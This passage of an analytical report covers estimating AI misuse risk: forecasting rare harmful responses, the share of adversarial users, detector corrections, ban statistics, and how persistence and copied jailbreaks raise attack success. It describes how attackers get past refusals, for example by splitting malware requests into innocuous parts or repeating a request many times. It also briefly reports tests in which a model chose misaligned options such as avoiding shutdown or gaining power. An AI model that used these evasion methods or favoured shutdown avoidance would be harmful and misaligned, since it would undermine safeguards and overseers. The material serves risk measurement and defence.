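When larger samples become too expensive, an operator can try to learn more from each query. In a pass-or-fail test, all refusals count the same, but one refused query might have a 1 in 100 chance of getting a harmful response next time and another a 1 in a billion chance. Jones and colleagues measure this probability, *q(c)*, for each query in a small test set, then use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

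A probability can be written as 10^(−*x*), where *x* is 3 for a chance of 1 in 1,000. The forecasting method assumes that the *x* of the riskiest query shrinks by the same proportion whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 queries typically has an *x* of 4, and the riskiest of 1,000 an *x* of 3, then each tenfold increase cuts *x* by a quarter. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have an *x* of 2.25, or a 0.6 percent chance of a harmful response, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have a 2 percent chance. This means that −log(−log *q*) rises in a straight line with log *n*, where *q* is the riskiest query's probability of a harmful response and *n* is the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, allows three kinds of tail under fairly general conditions, and the method assumes the Gumbel kind.

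Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on deliberate requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they used the Gumbel method to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the true value 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method.

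In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, they generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or health advice. None of the prompts was an attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, then answered two-option questions in which one option was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown or gaining power. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by only 0.05 on average. Forecasts of how often a prompt would lead the model to choose the misaligned option were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that two-option questions may not predict what a model does in open conversation.

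Frequencies are harder to forecast than maximums because small errors in the slope compound. In the example above, where *x* shrinks by 25 percent at each step, about one query in 6.6 million would have at least a 10 percent chance of a harmful response. The figure would be one in 84 million if *x* shrank by 20 percent, and one in 1.2 million if it shrank by 30 percent. At a billion queries a day, there would be about 12 such queries at 20 percent, 150 at 25 percent and 830 at 30 percent. Ten data points may not be enough to tell these slopes apart.

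The method also assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. An operator can come close to this by sampling its own recent traffic, but people find new uses for a model over time. The longest forecasts in the experiments covered a thousandfold increase in volume, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries in a day is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but their experiments did not test this, and the sensitivity to the slope is a reason for caution.

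### Measuring very small probabilities

Any such forecast depends on measuring *q(c)* for individual queries, which takes a lot of computation when the probability is tiny. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this directly from the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

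Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful response with a technique called importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model. To do this, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusing, and partly remove it. The unsafe version produces harmful responses often enough to study. They draw *k* responses from it and correct for the fact that the real model would have written them less often:

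estimate of *q(c)* = (1/*k*) Σ *h(x_i)* × *p(x_i)* / *u(x_i)*

Here *h(x_i)* is 1 if a judge finds response *x_i* harmful and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability that the real model would write that response, and *u* is the probability that the unsafe version would. If the real model is 10,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

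The unsafe version must not be too unsafe, because if it writes things that the real model would almost never write, a few responses with large weights dominate the estimate and make it unstable. The researchers therefore blended the two models, or let the unsafe one write only the opening words, and used a tenth of the questions to pick the best settings.

On the harmful questions described earlier, this method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, where plain sampling would usually find no failures. But the comparison left out questions for which plain sampling found nothing harmful in 10,000 responses, so it provides little support for estimates far below 1 in 10,000, such as the estimate of about 1 in 8 million for the question about xenophobic attitudes.

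Angell and colleagues also tried harmless questions, which matter more for *r*. They used 20 that invited flattery and 20 that invited made-up facts, including one about the mating habits of the nonexistent "Pacific Tree Octopus". Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when failures were rarer. They chose leading questions because a typical harmless one would almost never produce these failures, and they leave the frequencies in real use to future work. Their method can measure *q(c)* for a chosen query, but to get *r*, an operator would still have to apply it to a representative sample of benign traffic. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

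They did test whether results for some queries predict the risk from others. Results from 30 percent of 7,725 reworded harmful questions reliably predicted how likely the other 70 percent were to include a query above a given level of risk. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split could put rewordings of the same question in both.

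Some methods for estimating the probability of rare events can make a system look safer than it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on tiny models with one to four layers. In each case, the event was that the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token, which had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion of happening. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the event often found none and estimated its probability as exactly zero. An operator who put that zero into the mixture formula would conclude that ordinary use does no harm.

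Another method recombines parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent. It avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages, as when a chance of one in a million is split into six successive chances of one in ten. It was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the recombining method could score better when underestimates were penalized more heavily. An operator checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the recombining method, although it would inflate an estimate of average harm.

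### Production rates and public incidents

OpenAI and Google published their user, prompt and token counts without failure rates, so outsiders cannot use the counts to calculate how many harmful responses ChatGPT or Gemini gives to ordinary users. To interpret a published failure rate, readers would need to know how the company drew its sample, how many responses it graded, what it counted as a failure and how often its grader was wrong.

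Public incidents might offer a way around this. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents from news sites, social media and the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures. They kept the 68 with credible evidence and enough of the conversation to study. In one, Meta's BlenderBot chatbot falsely described a Dutch politician as a terrorist. They attribute 76 percent of the incidents to flaws in the model, 9 percent to other technical faults and 15 percent to intentional abuse. Misinformation was the most common problem, accounting for more than a third of the incidents.

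These percentages are good evidence that chatbots cause trouble without any attacker, but they do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many conversations the chatbots held in total. The incidents are also a selected sample, since companies keep some failures private and journalists favour strange or embarrassing ones. The collection covers harm to the organisation that ran the chatbot, mostly to its reputation, so it would miss a fraud that hurt only the victim. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating their collection as a quantitative benchmark.

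The 15 percent figure does not measure the attackers' share of harmful responses either. A user who gets a ridiculous answer may post a screenshot, but a criminal who gets working malware has good reason to keep it secret. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary failures becomes public, but only one in 100,000 successful attacks does. A collection of 85 ordinary failures and 15 successful attacks would then represent 85,000 ordinary failures and 1.5 million successful attacks.

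## Estimating the share of adversarial users

The adversarial share *p* is much harder to estimate than query volume or the benign failure rate, because a criminal who keeps quiet about working malware also has good reason to look ordinary in the operator's logs. A grader can measure a failure rate by judging only the responses, but measuring *p* requires judging what the sender of a query meant to do with the answer, and the query often doesn't reveal that.

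OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could come from almost anyone, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. In one case, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious code, so the developer asked for components that were harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere. A reviewer who saw only one of these requests might well have counted it as benign. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging each exchange separately.

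Counting people is also difficult. The malware developer used several accounts. In another case, each account in a Korean-language cluster focused on one task, such as converting a browser extension, so someone reviewing a single account might have noticed nothing remarkable. One account can also represent many people. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* uses the term "users" for both the businesses that build products on its Claude models and the people who use those products. If one of those people asks for malware, Anthropic may be able to trace the request only to the business.

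### The share depends on the unit

The same attackers can make up very different shares of a service's users, accounts, conversations, queries and revenue. The invented service has 100 million users on an average day, of whom 5,000 are adversarial. Suppose each adversarial user holds four accounts and everyone else holds one. Adversarial users start a new conversation whenever the model refuses, so they have ten short conversations a day, while the average user has two. They pay $1 a day for the best plan, while the average user brings in 10 cents.

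| Unit | What the share measures | Adversarial amount per day | Total per day | Adversarial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People who are adversarial | 5,000 | 100 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Accounts | Accounts that adversarial users hold | 20,000 | 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Conversations | Conversations that adversarial users start | 50,000 | 200 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| Queries | Queries that adversarial users send | 100,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
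| Revenue | Income that adversarial users bring in | $5,000 | $10 million | 1 in 2,000 |

The largest of these shares is ten times the smallest. The mixture formula uses the share of queries, and a share of accounts converts to it in the same way as a share of users. An adversarial account sends 5 queries a day and an average account sends 10, so a 0.0002 share of accounts becomes a 0.0002 × 5/10 = 0.0001 share of queries. The query rate of adversarial accounts is hard to obtain, because the operator can measure it only for accounts it has caught.

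The share of adversarial users also depends on the period measured. If a different 5,000 people attacked the service each day and then gave up, about 900,000 people would attack it in half a year. Most ordinary users come back, so the service might have only 300 million different users in that time. Adversarial users would then make up 1 in 330 of the half-year's users, compared with 1 in 20,000 on any one day.

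### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Nobody can read a billion queries a day, so an operator has to rely on a classifier, here a program that flags queries it judges to be adversarial. Its sensitivity is the fraction of adversarial queries that it flags, and its specificity is the fraction of benign queries that it leaves alone. The flagged share of traffic, *f*, includes both correct flags and false alarms:

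*f* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the true share:

*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The correction matters most when the disease is rare.

Suppose the invented service's classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999. Each day it flags 90,000 of the 100,000 adversarial queries and one in 1,000 of the 999.9 million benign queries, or 999,900. Only about 8 percent of the flags are right. The flagged share is about 0.11 percent of all queries, so an operator who reported it as the adversarial share would overstate the true share of 0.01 percent by a factor of about 11.

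The correction recovers the true share only if the operator knows the specificity almost exactly. In the next table, the operator believes the specificity is 0.999, but the true value is slightly higher or lower.

| Actual specificity | Flagged share | Estimated adversarial share of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9989 | 0.119% | 0.00021 |
| 0.9990 | 0.109% | 0.00010 |
| 0.9991 | 0.099% | −0.00001 |

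An error of one ten-thousandth in the specificity either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Errors in sensitivity change it much less. If the operator believed the sensitivity was 0.9 and it was really 0.8, the estimate would be 11 percent too low.

Measuring specificity this precisely takes a very large sample. If the operator ran the classifier on 100,000 queries known to be benign, it would expect about 100 false alarms, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 81 to 122. Across that interval, the corrected share ranges from below zero to about 3 in 10,000. To estimate the share to within 20 percent, the operator would need about 12 million benign queries and would have to be sure that almost none came from attackers.

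A cheaper way is to have people check a random sample of the flags. Then

*p* = *f* × (fraction of flags that are right) / sensitivity

and the specificity drops out. Out of 1,000 flags, reviewers should find about 83 that are right, which is enough to estimate the share to within about 20 percent. The reviewers must be accurate, however. If they wrongly confirmed 2 percent of the false alarms, they would add about 18 to the 83 and make the estimate more than a fifth too high.

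This method still depends on the classifier's sensitivity, which the operator can measure only on known attacks. If the classifier catches 90 percent of known attacks but only 30 percent of all attacks, the true share is three times the estimate.

### Jailbreak attempts in real conversations

Jailbreaks are easier to recognise than most adversarial queries. They are wordings that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and many people copy them from public websites. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023 to test detectors. They took the benign queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and first had to remove any jailbreaks.

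To find jailbreaks, they gave each WildChat prompt to Mistral, a small open model, and used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag harmful responses. They then read the 1,200 prompts with flagged responses and found 54 jailbreaks. That is about 1 in 365 of the roughly 19,700 prompts, with a range of about 1 in 490 to 1 in 280 due to sampling error. The true rate was probably higher, because this search would miss any jailbreak that didn't produce a harmful response from Mistral or whose harmful response the moderation tool didn't flag.

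At that rate, a service with a billion queries a day would receive 2.7 million jailbreak attempts a day, 27 times the number of adversarial queries in the invented example. But the rate is a poor estimate of *p* for a commercial service today. The conversations are from 2023 and came through a publicly exposed connection to a model, which may have attracted unusual users. Counting jailbreak attempts also includes some people who are only curious, and can miss adversaries like the malware developer in OpenAI's report, who got useful code with requests that looked innocent.

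The count also depends heavily on the definition. Piet and colleagues wanted only universal jailbreaks, which work with almost any harmful request. Of 2,674 prompts that an earlier collection had labelled as jailbreaks, they found only 938 that were universal. Many of the others were role-play stories written to obtain one particular piece of explicit content.

The researchers fixed the number of jailbreak attempts in the dataset, so it can't show whether attempts became more or less common. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on which ones worked. Half the draws imitated novices, who pick the jailbreaks with the most votes, and half imitated experienced users, who pick those gaining votes fastest. The dataset shows how the mix of jailbreaks may have changed over the ten months, but not how many people used them.

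That change in the mix made detectors less sensitive. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. By itself, this would lower an operator's estimate of the share by only about 5 percent. When the researchers retrained the detector every week on its own labels, it caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period and raised false alarms on 0.1 percent of benign queries. But they assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

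Even a detector this good would have trouble with real traffic. Jailbreaks make up about 17 percent of the dataset, so more than 99 percent of the detector's flags there would be correct. If jailbreaks made up one query in 10,000, only about 9 percent would be correct, slightly more than for the invented classifier, which has a sensitivity of 90 percent. The higher sensitivity helps so little because nearly all the errors are false alarms, which it doesn't reduce.

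Retraining works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones, so Piet and colleagues also built a method for finding unfamiliar ones. It takes a prompt that has produced a harmful response and replaces the harmful request with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the model's responses contain at least five kinds of harm, the method classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. It missed 4.1 percent of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector, but caught some new kinds that the detector had missed. An operator could use the method to check whether an estimate of the detector's sensitivity is out of date.

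### What bans and revenue measure

Operators also publish figures on the users they catch breaking their rules. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). In July 2026, it reported 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of that year (Anthropic, 2026).

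The July page does not include the total number of accounts, so estimating the share that Anthropic banned requires guessing the total. Anthropic banned about 11 percent of accounts if there were 100 million during those six months, and about 1 percent if there were a billion. Even the right total would only give a share of accounts rather than users, since a person who had ten accounts banned would count ten times.

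The grounds for a ban extend well beyond attempts to do harm. The 2025 page mentions only violations of the Usage Policy, but both 2026 pages also list Anthropic's terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Someone who used Claude only for office work, but in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, could therefore be counted in the same total as a malware author. The July page doesn't break down the bans by reason.

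The wider grounds alone cannot account for the jump from 1.45 million to 11.4 million, because the pages for both periods list the same grounds. Anthropic may have become stricter or better at detection, or people may have opened more replacement accounts. The company also grew very quickly, with revenue rising from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts revenue for the whole of 2025 at nearly $4.6 billion, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the second half.

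| Period | Banned accounts | Revenue | Bans per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | $1.16 billion | about 590 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | about $3.4 billion | about 420 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | $16.3 billion | about 700 |

Between the first and last of these periods, bans grew about 17-fold and revenue 14-fold. Business growth might therefore explain much of the rise in bans, even if the share of users who break the rules did not increase. This is weak evidence, because revenue is a poor guide to the number of accounts. In 2025, customers who paid by usage brought in about $3.8 billion, and subscriptions only $789 million.

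Some of the bans were mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3 percent of the number appealed. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 percent. Fewer than 4 in 100 banned accounts led to an appeal in either period. If the bans that were not appealed in the first half of 2026 were wrong as often as those that were, Anthropic banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake in that period. The real number could be much lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

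Changes in the rules make counts of rule-breakers harder to compare over time, because the number can change even if everybody behaves as before. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes that took effect on September 15, 2025, in the middle of one reporting period. Another revision took effect on November 12, 2026. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it prohibits networks of fake websites meant to influence AI answers but drops a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. The revision also prohibits sustained cruelty toward Claude, although Anthropic expects to respond mainly by ending the conversation, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*.

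Anthropic has also estimated how much of its revenue comes from customers who break its rules. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs to sell shares to the American public. The filing attributes 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who violated the company's rules, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate covers revenue from before Anthropic limited or ended their access. An amended filing of November 2 repeats the range and gives total revenue of $33.242 billion for the period, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). These customers therefore paid between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion.

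The filing does not identify these customers, and press accounts emphasise different groups. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says they probably include other AI companies that trained their own models on Claude's responses. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) attributes the money to buyers of unofficial access and describes a market of middlemen who constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts. Either group could break Anthropic's rules on a very large scale without asking for anything harmful.

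A few large customers can also account for most of a given share of revenue. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express. A customer who spends $1 million a year brings in as much as about 4,200 people on a $20-a-month plan. The 5 to 7 percent of revenue could therefore come from a tiny fraction of customers, while a much larger number of people on free accounts would add nothing to it.

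An analyst who nevertheless used 5 percent as the adversarial share of queries in the invented service would get 50 million adversarial queries a day. With the earlier success rate and harm figure, the expected harm would be $2.5 billion a day, 500 times the correct figure of $5 million.

Anthropic expects the revenue share to fall because it expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September. It also warns that the estimate may change as it finds violations it missed, and that some customers may return through replacement accounts. A lower figure next year could mean fewer customers break the rules, or that more violators avoid detection.

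### Why detected misuse can be both too low and too high

Operators usually detect only part of the serious misuse of their systems. Serious attackers have the most to lose from discovery, so they hide their purpose and spread their work over several accounts. Some also use several companies' models, so no single company can see everything they do. For example, OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts whose owners had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and had also asked it about automating more of the work with the rival model DeepSeek.

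OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. This count is a minimum, and it can't be converted into a share of users because a network might be anything from one person with a few accounts to a criminal business with a large staff.

OpenAI estimates in the same report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. This ratio can be converted to a share only if one of the two rates is known. For example, if 3 in every 10,000 conversations were about identifying a scam, at least 1 in 10,000 would be about running one. OpenAI's summary does not specify whether "often" refers to people, conversations or queries. Use for running scams is also harder to detect than use for identifying them, because a person who asks whether an email is a scam states their purpose, while a scammer may only ask for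 a translation. If OpenAI missed a larger share of the scam-running use, the true ratio is lower than its estimate.

A count of all rule-breaking can overstate the number of accounts used for serious misuse. Suppose an operator bans a million accounts in half a year. Reviewers examine 10,000 of them at random and find 100 whose owners tried to cause serious harm, which suggests about 10,000 such accounts among the million. If the operator catches only a quarter of such accounts, the true number is about 40,000, and the ban count is 25 times too high.

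The detection rate of a quarter is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, but an operator can estimate it from a second source of cases. Suppose security companies and other AI developers independently identify 400 accounts on the service that people used for serious harm, and the operator had already caught 100 of them. Its detection rate is then about 25 percent. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

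OpenAI's cases suggest that such outside leads exist. The Korean-language accounts' activity overlapped with activity described in a report by Trellix, a security company, on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. In another case, phishing messages reportedly came from an email address also registered to a ChatGPT account.

The calculation assumes that an account caught by one source is no more likely to be caught by the other. Careless attackers are probably easier for both sources to catch. If so, the two sources overlap more than they would by chance, the operator overestimates its detection rate, and the estimate of 40,000 accounts is too low. Attackers careful enough to escape both sources do not affect the overlap, so the method provides no evidence about how many there are.

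## How skill and repeated attempts set the success rate

Attackers careful enough to avoid detection are probably also better than average at getting what they want from a model, so the adversarial success rate *s* depends on who is attacking. It also depends on how often they try, since an attack that usually fails on the first try may work on most requests within a thousand tries.

### What attacker tiers group together

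An attacker tier groups people with similar skill and resources, so that one success rate and one harm figure describe all of them reasonably well. Resources include money, time, computing power and colleagues. A lone fraudster might try a request a few times and give up, whereas a state-level team can assign staff to the problem for months.

An attacker needs the ability to get past the model's safeguards and the ability to use the answer, and the two do not always go together. A trained chemist may not know how to get around a refusal, and a teenager who breaks chatbots for fun may never have worked in a laboratory. In the tiered version of the mixture formula, the first ability mostly affects the success rate *s_k*, and the second mostly affects *h_k*, the harm that follows a harmful response. Analysts who rank attackers on a single scale from novice to expert assume that the two abilities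 rise together.

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and grouped the scores into low, medium, high and critical. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second six months.

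The score adds three parts: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Adding them prevents a single zero from making the whole score zero, as it would in the usual security analysis formula, which multiplies its factors. Under that formula, an account that had produced working malware but had no known victim would score zero, even though a security team would want to look at it. However, Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so an analyst cannot use them as estimates of *s_k* or *h_k*.

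The rise in scores does not show that attackers became more skilled. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. Leaving skill out of the score hardly changed the ranking of the accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic explains that the model now does technical work that attackers once had to do themselves.

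The stage of the attack at which people used the model was more informative. Two thirds of the accounts used it to write malware, which is preparation. Only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into, and these averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. One state-sponsored spying operation received the maximum score of 100. The people behind it used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts, but they had set up the model to carry out much of the operation on its own.

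If this pattern holds more widely, sorting attackers into tiers by personal skill will misplace some of them. A mediocre programmer with a well-built automated system may achieve what an analyst expects only of a professional team. Grouping attackers by what they can do with the model's help would make more sense.

### Why banned accounts do not give the mix of skills

The tiered formula also needs the fraction of adversarial queries that comes from each tier. The 832 accounts are an unreliable source for these fractions because they are a selected sample. Anthropic first had to catch the users, and Guru and colleagues then kept only the banned accounts with enough detail about the malicious activity to classify the techniques. An attacker who made one clumsy request and left would probably not have been included.

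Selection can greatly distort the apparent share of experts among attackers. Suppose 95,000 beginners and 5,000 experts attack a service, so that experts make up 5 percent of attackers, and the operator catches and documents one beginner in 100. If it also documents one expert in ten, because experts do more and leave longer records, its sample contains 950 beginners and 500 experts, and experts appear to make up 34 percent of attackers. If experts hide well and the operator documents only one expert in 1,000, the sample contains five experts, or about 0.5 percent.

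Selection can also produce a trend. Guru and colleagues note that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33.5 to 56.1 percent. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at finding and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is a big change for six months, but a new classifier aimed at the worst behaviour might produce it. As another sign of a real shift, the researchers point out that attackers' use of the model to identify accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent while their use of it for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. But these figures come from the same selected accounts, so a change in detection could have affected them too.

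The sample still shows what attackers can do. One account in which a low-skilled user carried out an advanced operation proves that this is possible, but it doesn't show how common such users are.

### How complicated real jailbreaks are

Public collections of conversations avoid some of this selection because they include people whom no operator has banned. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six collections with 2.2 million conversations to find out whether jailbreaks are more complicated than ordinary messages. Some collections came from general chat services, and others came from hacking competitions or a site where people shared their strangest exchanges.

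The researchers measured complexity in a dozen ways, including message length, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading, and how predictable the text was to a small language model. Of 36 comparisons between types of conversation, 33 showed negligible differences. The largest difference was in length, and it was small. A randomly chosen message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation about 60 percent of the time.

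Creo and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks written by ordinary people have reached a limit in complexity. In the one collection that covered a long enough period, users' messages hardly changed, while the model's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers attribute the improvement to model updates. On this view, developers do not face an endless arms race with the public.

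This conclusion rests on a definition that fits adversarial users poorly. The researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if an automated tool rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if it rated the model's answers as toxic too, whatever the user intended. By this measure, about 5 percent of the conversations were attempts, and a third of those succeeded. This definition could count a user who swears at a chatbot as an attacker, and it would miss a criminal who politely asks for malware. These figures therefore don't estimate the share of adversarial users or the success rate of their attacks.

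Simple text is also weak evidence of low skill, because a short message might be the result of a week of experiments, which none of the measures would detect. The conversations are more than two years old, so they predate attackers who can have a capable model write and test messages for them. The study does suggest that a successful jailbreak need not look complicated, so detectors that rely on odd or elaborate wording could miss some attacks.

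Creo and colleagues see one serious threat to the ceiling they describe. Researchers or other advanced attackers could develop a method that ordinary people would never have found but could then copy.

### When novices borrow an expert's method

Someone who copies an attack needs the skill to use it but not the skill to invent it. Once an expert publishes a universal jailbreak, a beginner who follows the instructions may succeed as often as the expert, even though the beginner's other abilities stay the same.

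The hypothetical service described earlier receives 95,000 queries a day from beginners, who succeed 1 percent of the time, and 5,000 from experts, who succeed 81 percent of the time. Together they obtain 5,000 harmful responses a day. If beginners use a published expert method for a tenth of their queries, and it works as well for them as for experts, those 9,500 queries produce 7,695 harmful responses and the daily total rises to 12,600. If they use it for all their queries, the total is 81,000, more than 16 times the original figure, although nobody has become more skilled and the number of attackers has not changed.

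An operator's estimate of *s* can therefore go out of date in a day, because a better method can start circulating even if the mix of attackers changes slowly. The operator can reverse the resulting jump in *s* by blocking the method. For a service with these attackers, the time between a method's publication and its blocking may matter more than the attackers' average skill.

The expected harm would probably rise less than the number of harmful responses, because the new successes come from beginners, many of whom will not know how to use the answers. An analyst who moved the whole group into the expert tier would overestimate the harm by giving them the experts' harm figure as well as the experts' success rate.

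Models may also reduce the cost of each attack. In September 2026, Anthropic published a further set of misuse cases, covering December 2025 to August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) puts the largest group of cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". If attacks cost less, people with the same skill can afford more of them.

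### One try and many tries

Persistence can replace skill to a surprising degree. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model from Meta, in their original wording. None got a harmful answer in the baseline test. The researchers then repeated each request 100 times unchanged, and half of the requests succeeded according to the stricter of their judges.

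Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model, using 160 requests from a published comparison of 17 attack methods. The best method in that comparison had succeeded on 88 percent of the requests, with about 50 tries per request. Plain repetition, also with 50 tries, succeeded on 83 percent. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little. Most of the other methods had done much worse than plain repetition.

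ASR@1, the success rate with one try at each request, is also the average success rate per try. ASR@1 alone does not determine ASR@N, the success rate with N tries. Chouldechova and colleagues varied how randomly the model chose its words and sampled 49 answers to each request. ASR@1 stayed near 20 percent in all but the most random settings, while ASR@49 rose steadily as randomness increased.

The reason is that the success rate varies between requests. Suppose one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do. ASR@1 is 20 percent, and the share of requests that succeed is still 20 percent after a million tries. If every request instead succeeds one time in five, ASR@1 is also 20 percent, but practically all requests succeed at least once in 49 tries. More randomness moved many requests from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which becomes a large chance over many tries.

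### SABER's formula for repeated tries

Feng and colleagues built a prediction method on this variation, called SABER ("scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk"). They assume that each request has its own fixed success rate per try, *θ*, and that tries are independent. They model how *θ* varies across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, *α* and *β*, set the distribution's shape, and its average, *α*/(*α* + *β*), equals ASR@1. A small *α* means that many requests have success rates close to zero.

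For a single request, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − *θ*)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the fraction of requests that hold out against N tries:

1 − ASR@N = Γ(*α* + *β*) Γ(*β* + N) / [Γ(*β*) Γ(*α* + *β* + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. When N is large, the two terms that contain N simplify to N^(−*α*), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − *C* N^(−*α*), with *C* = Γ(*α* + *β*)/Γ(*β*)

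The exponent *α* controls how quickly extra tries raise the success rate. With *α* = 0.4, ten times as many tries reduce the fraction of requests that have not yet succeeded by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. With *α* = 1, the same increase would reduce it tenfold. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows faster when *α* is large, although they write the opposite in one passage.

The next table uses *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4, which were chosen for simulations. With these values, *C* is about 1.69 and ASR@1 is 9.1 percent. The last column shows the results if every request had exactly that 9.1 percent success rate. The SABER figures for one and ten tries come from the exact formula because the approximation needs a large N.

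| Tries per request (N) | ASR@N with SABER | ASR@N if all requests were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 73% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

Attackers succeed on the easy requests early, so the share of requests they have succeeded on rises more slowly as the hard ones remain. An attacker needs about 1,200 tries per request to succeed on 90 percent of requests, and about 6,600 to succeed on 95 percent. A tester who applied the average success rate to every request would think that 100 tries were enough for nearly all of them.

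### Predicting the rate at 1,000 tries

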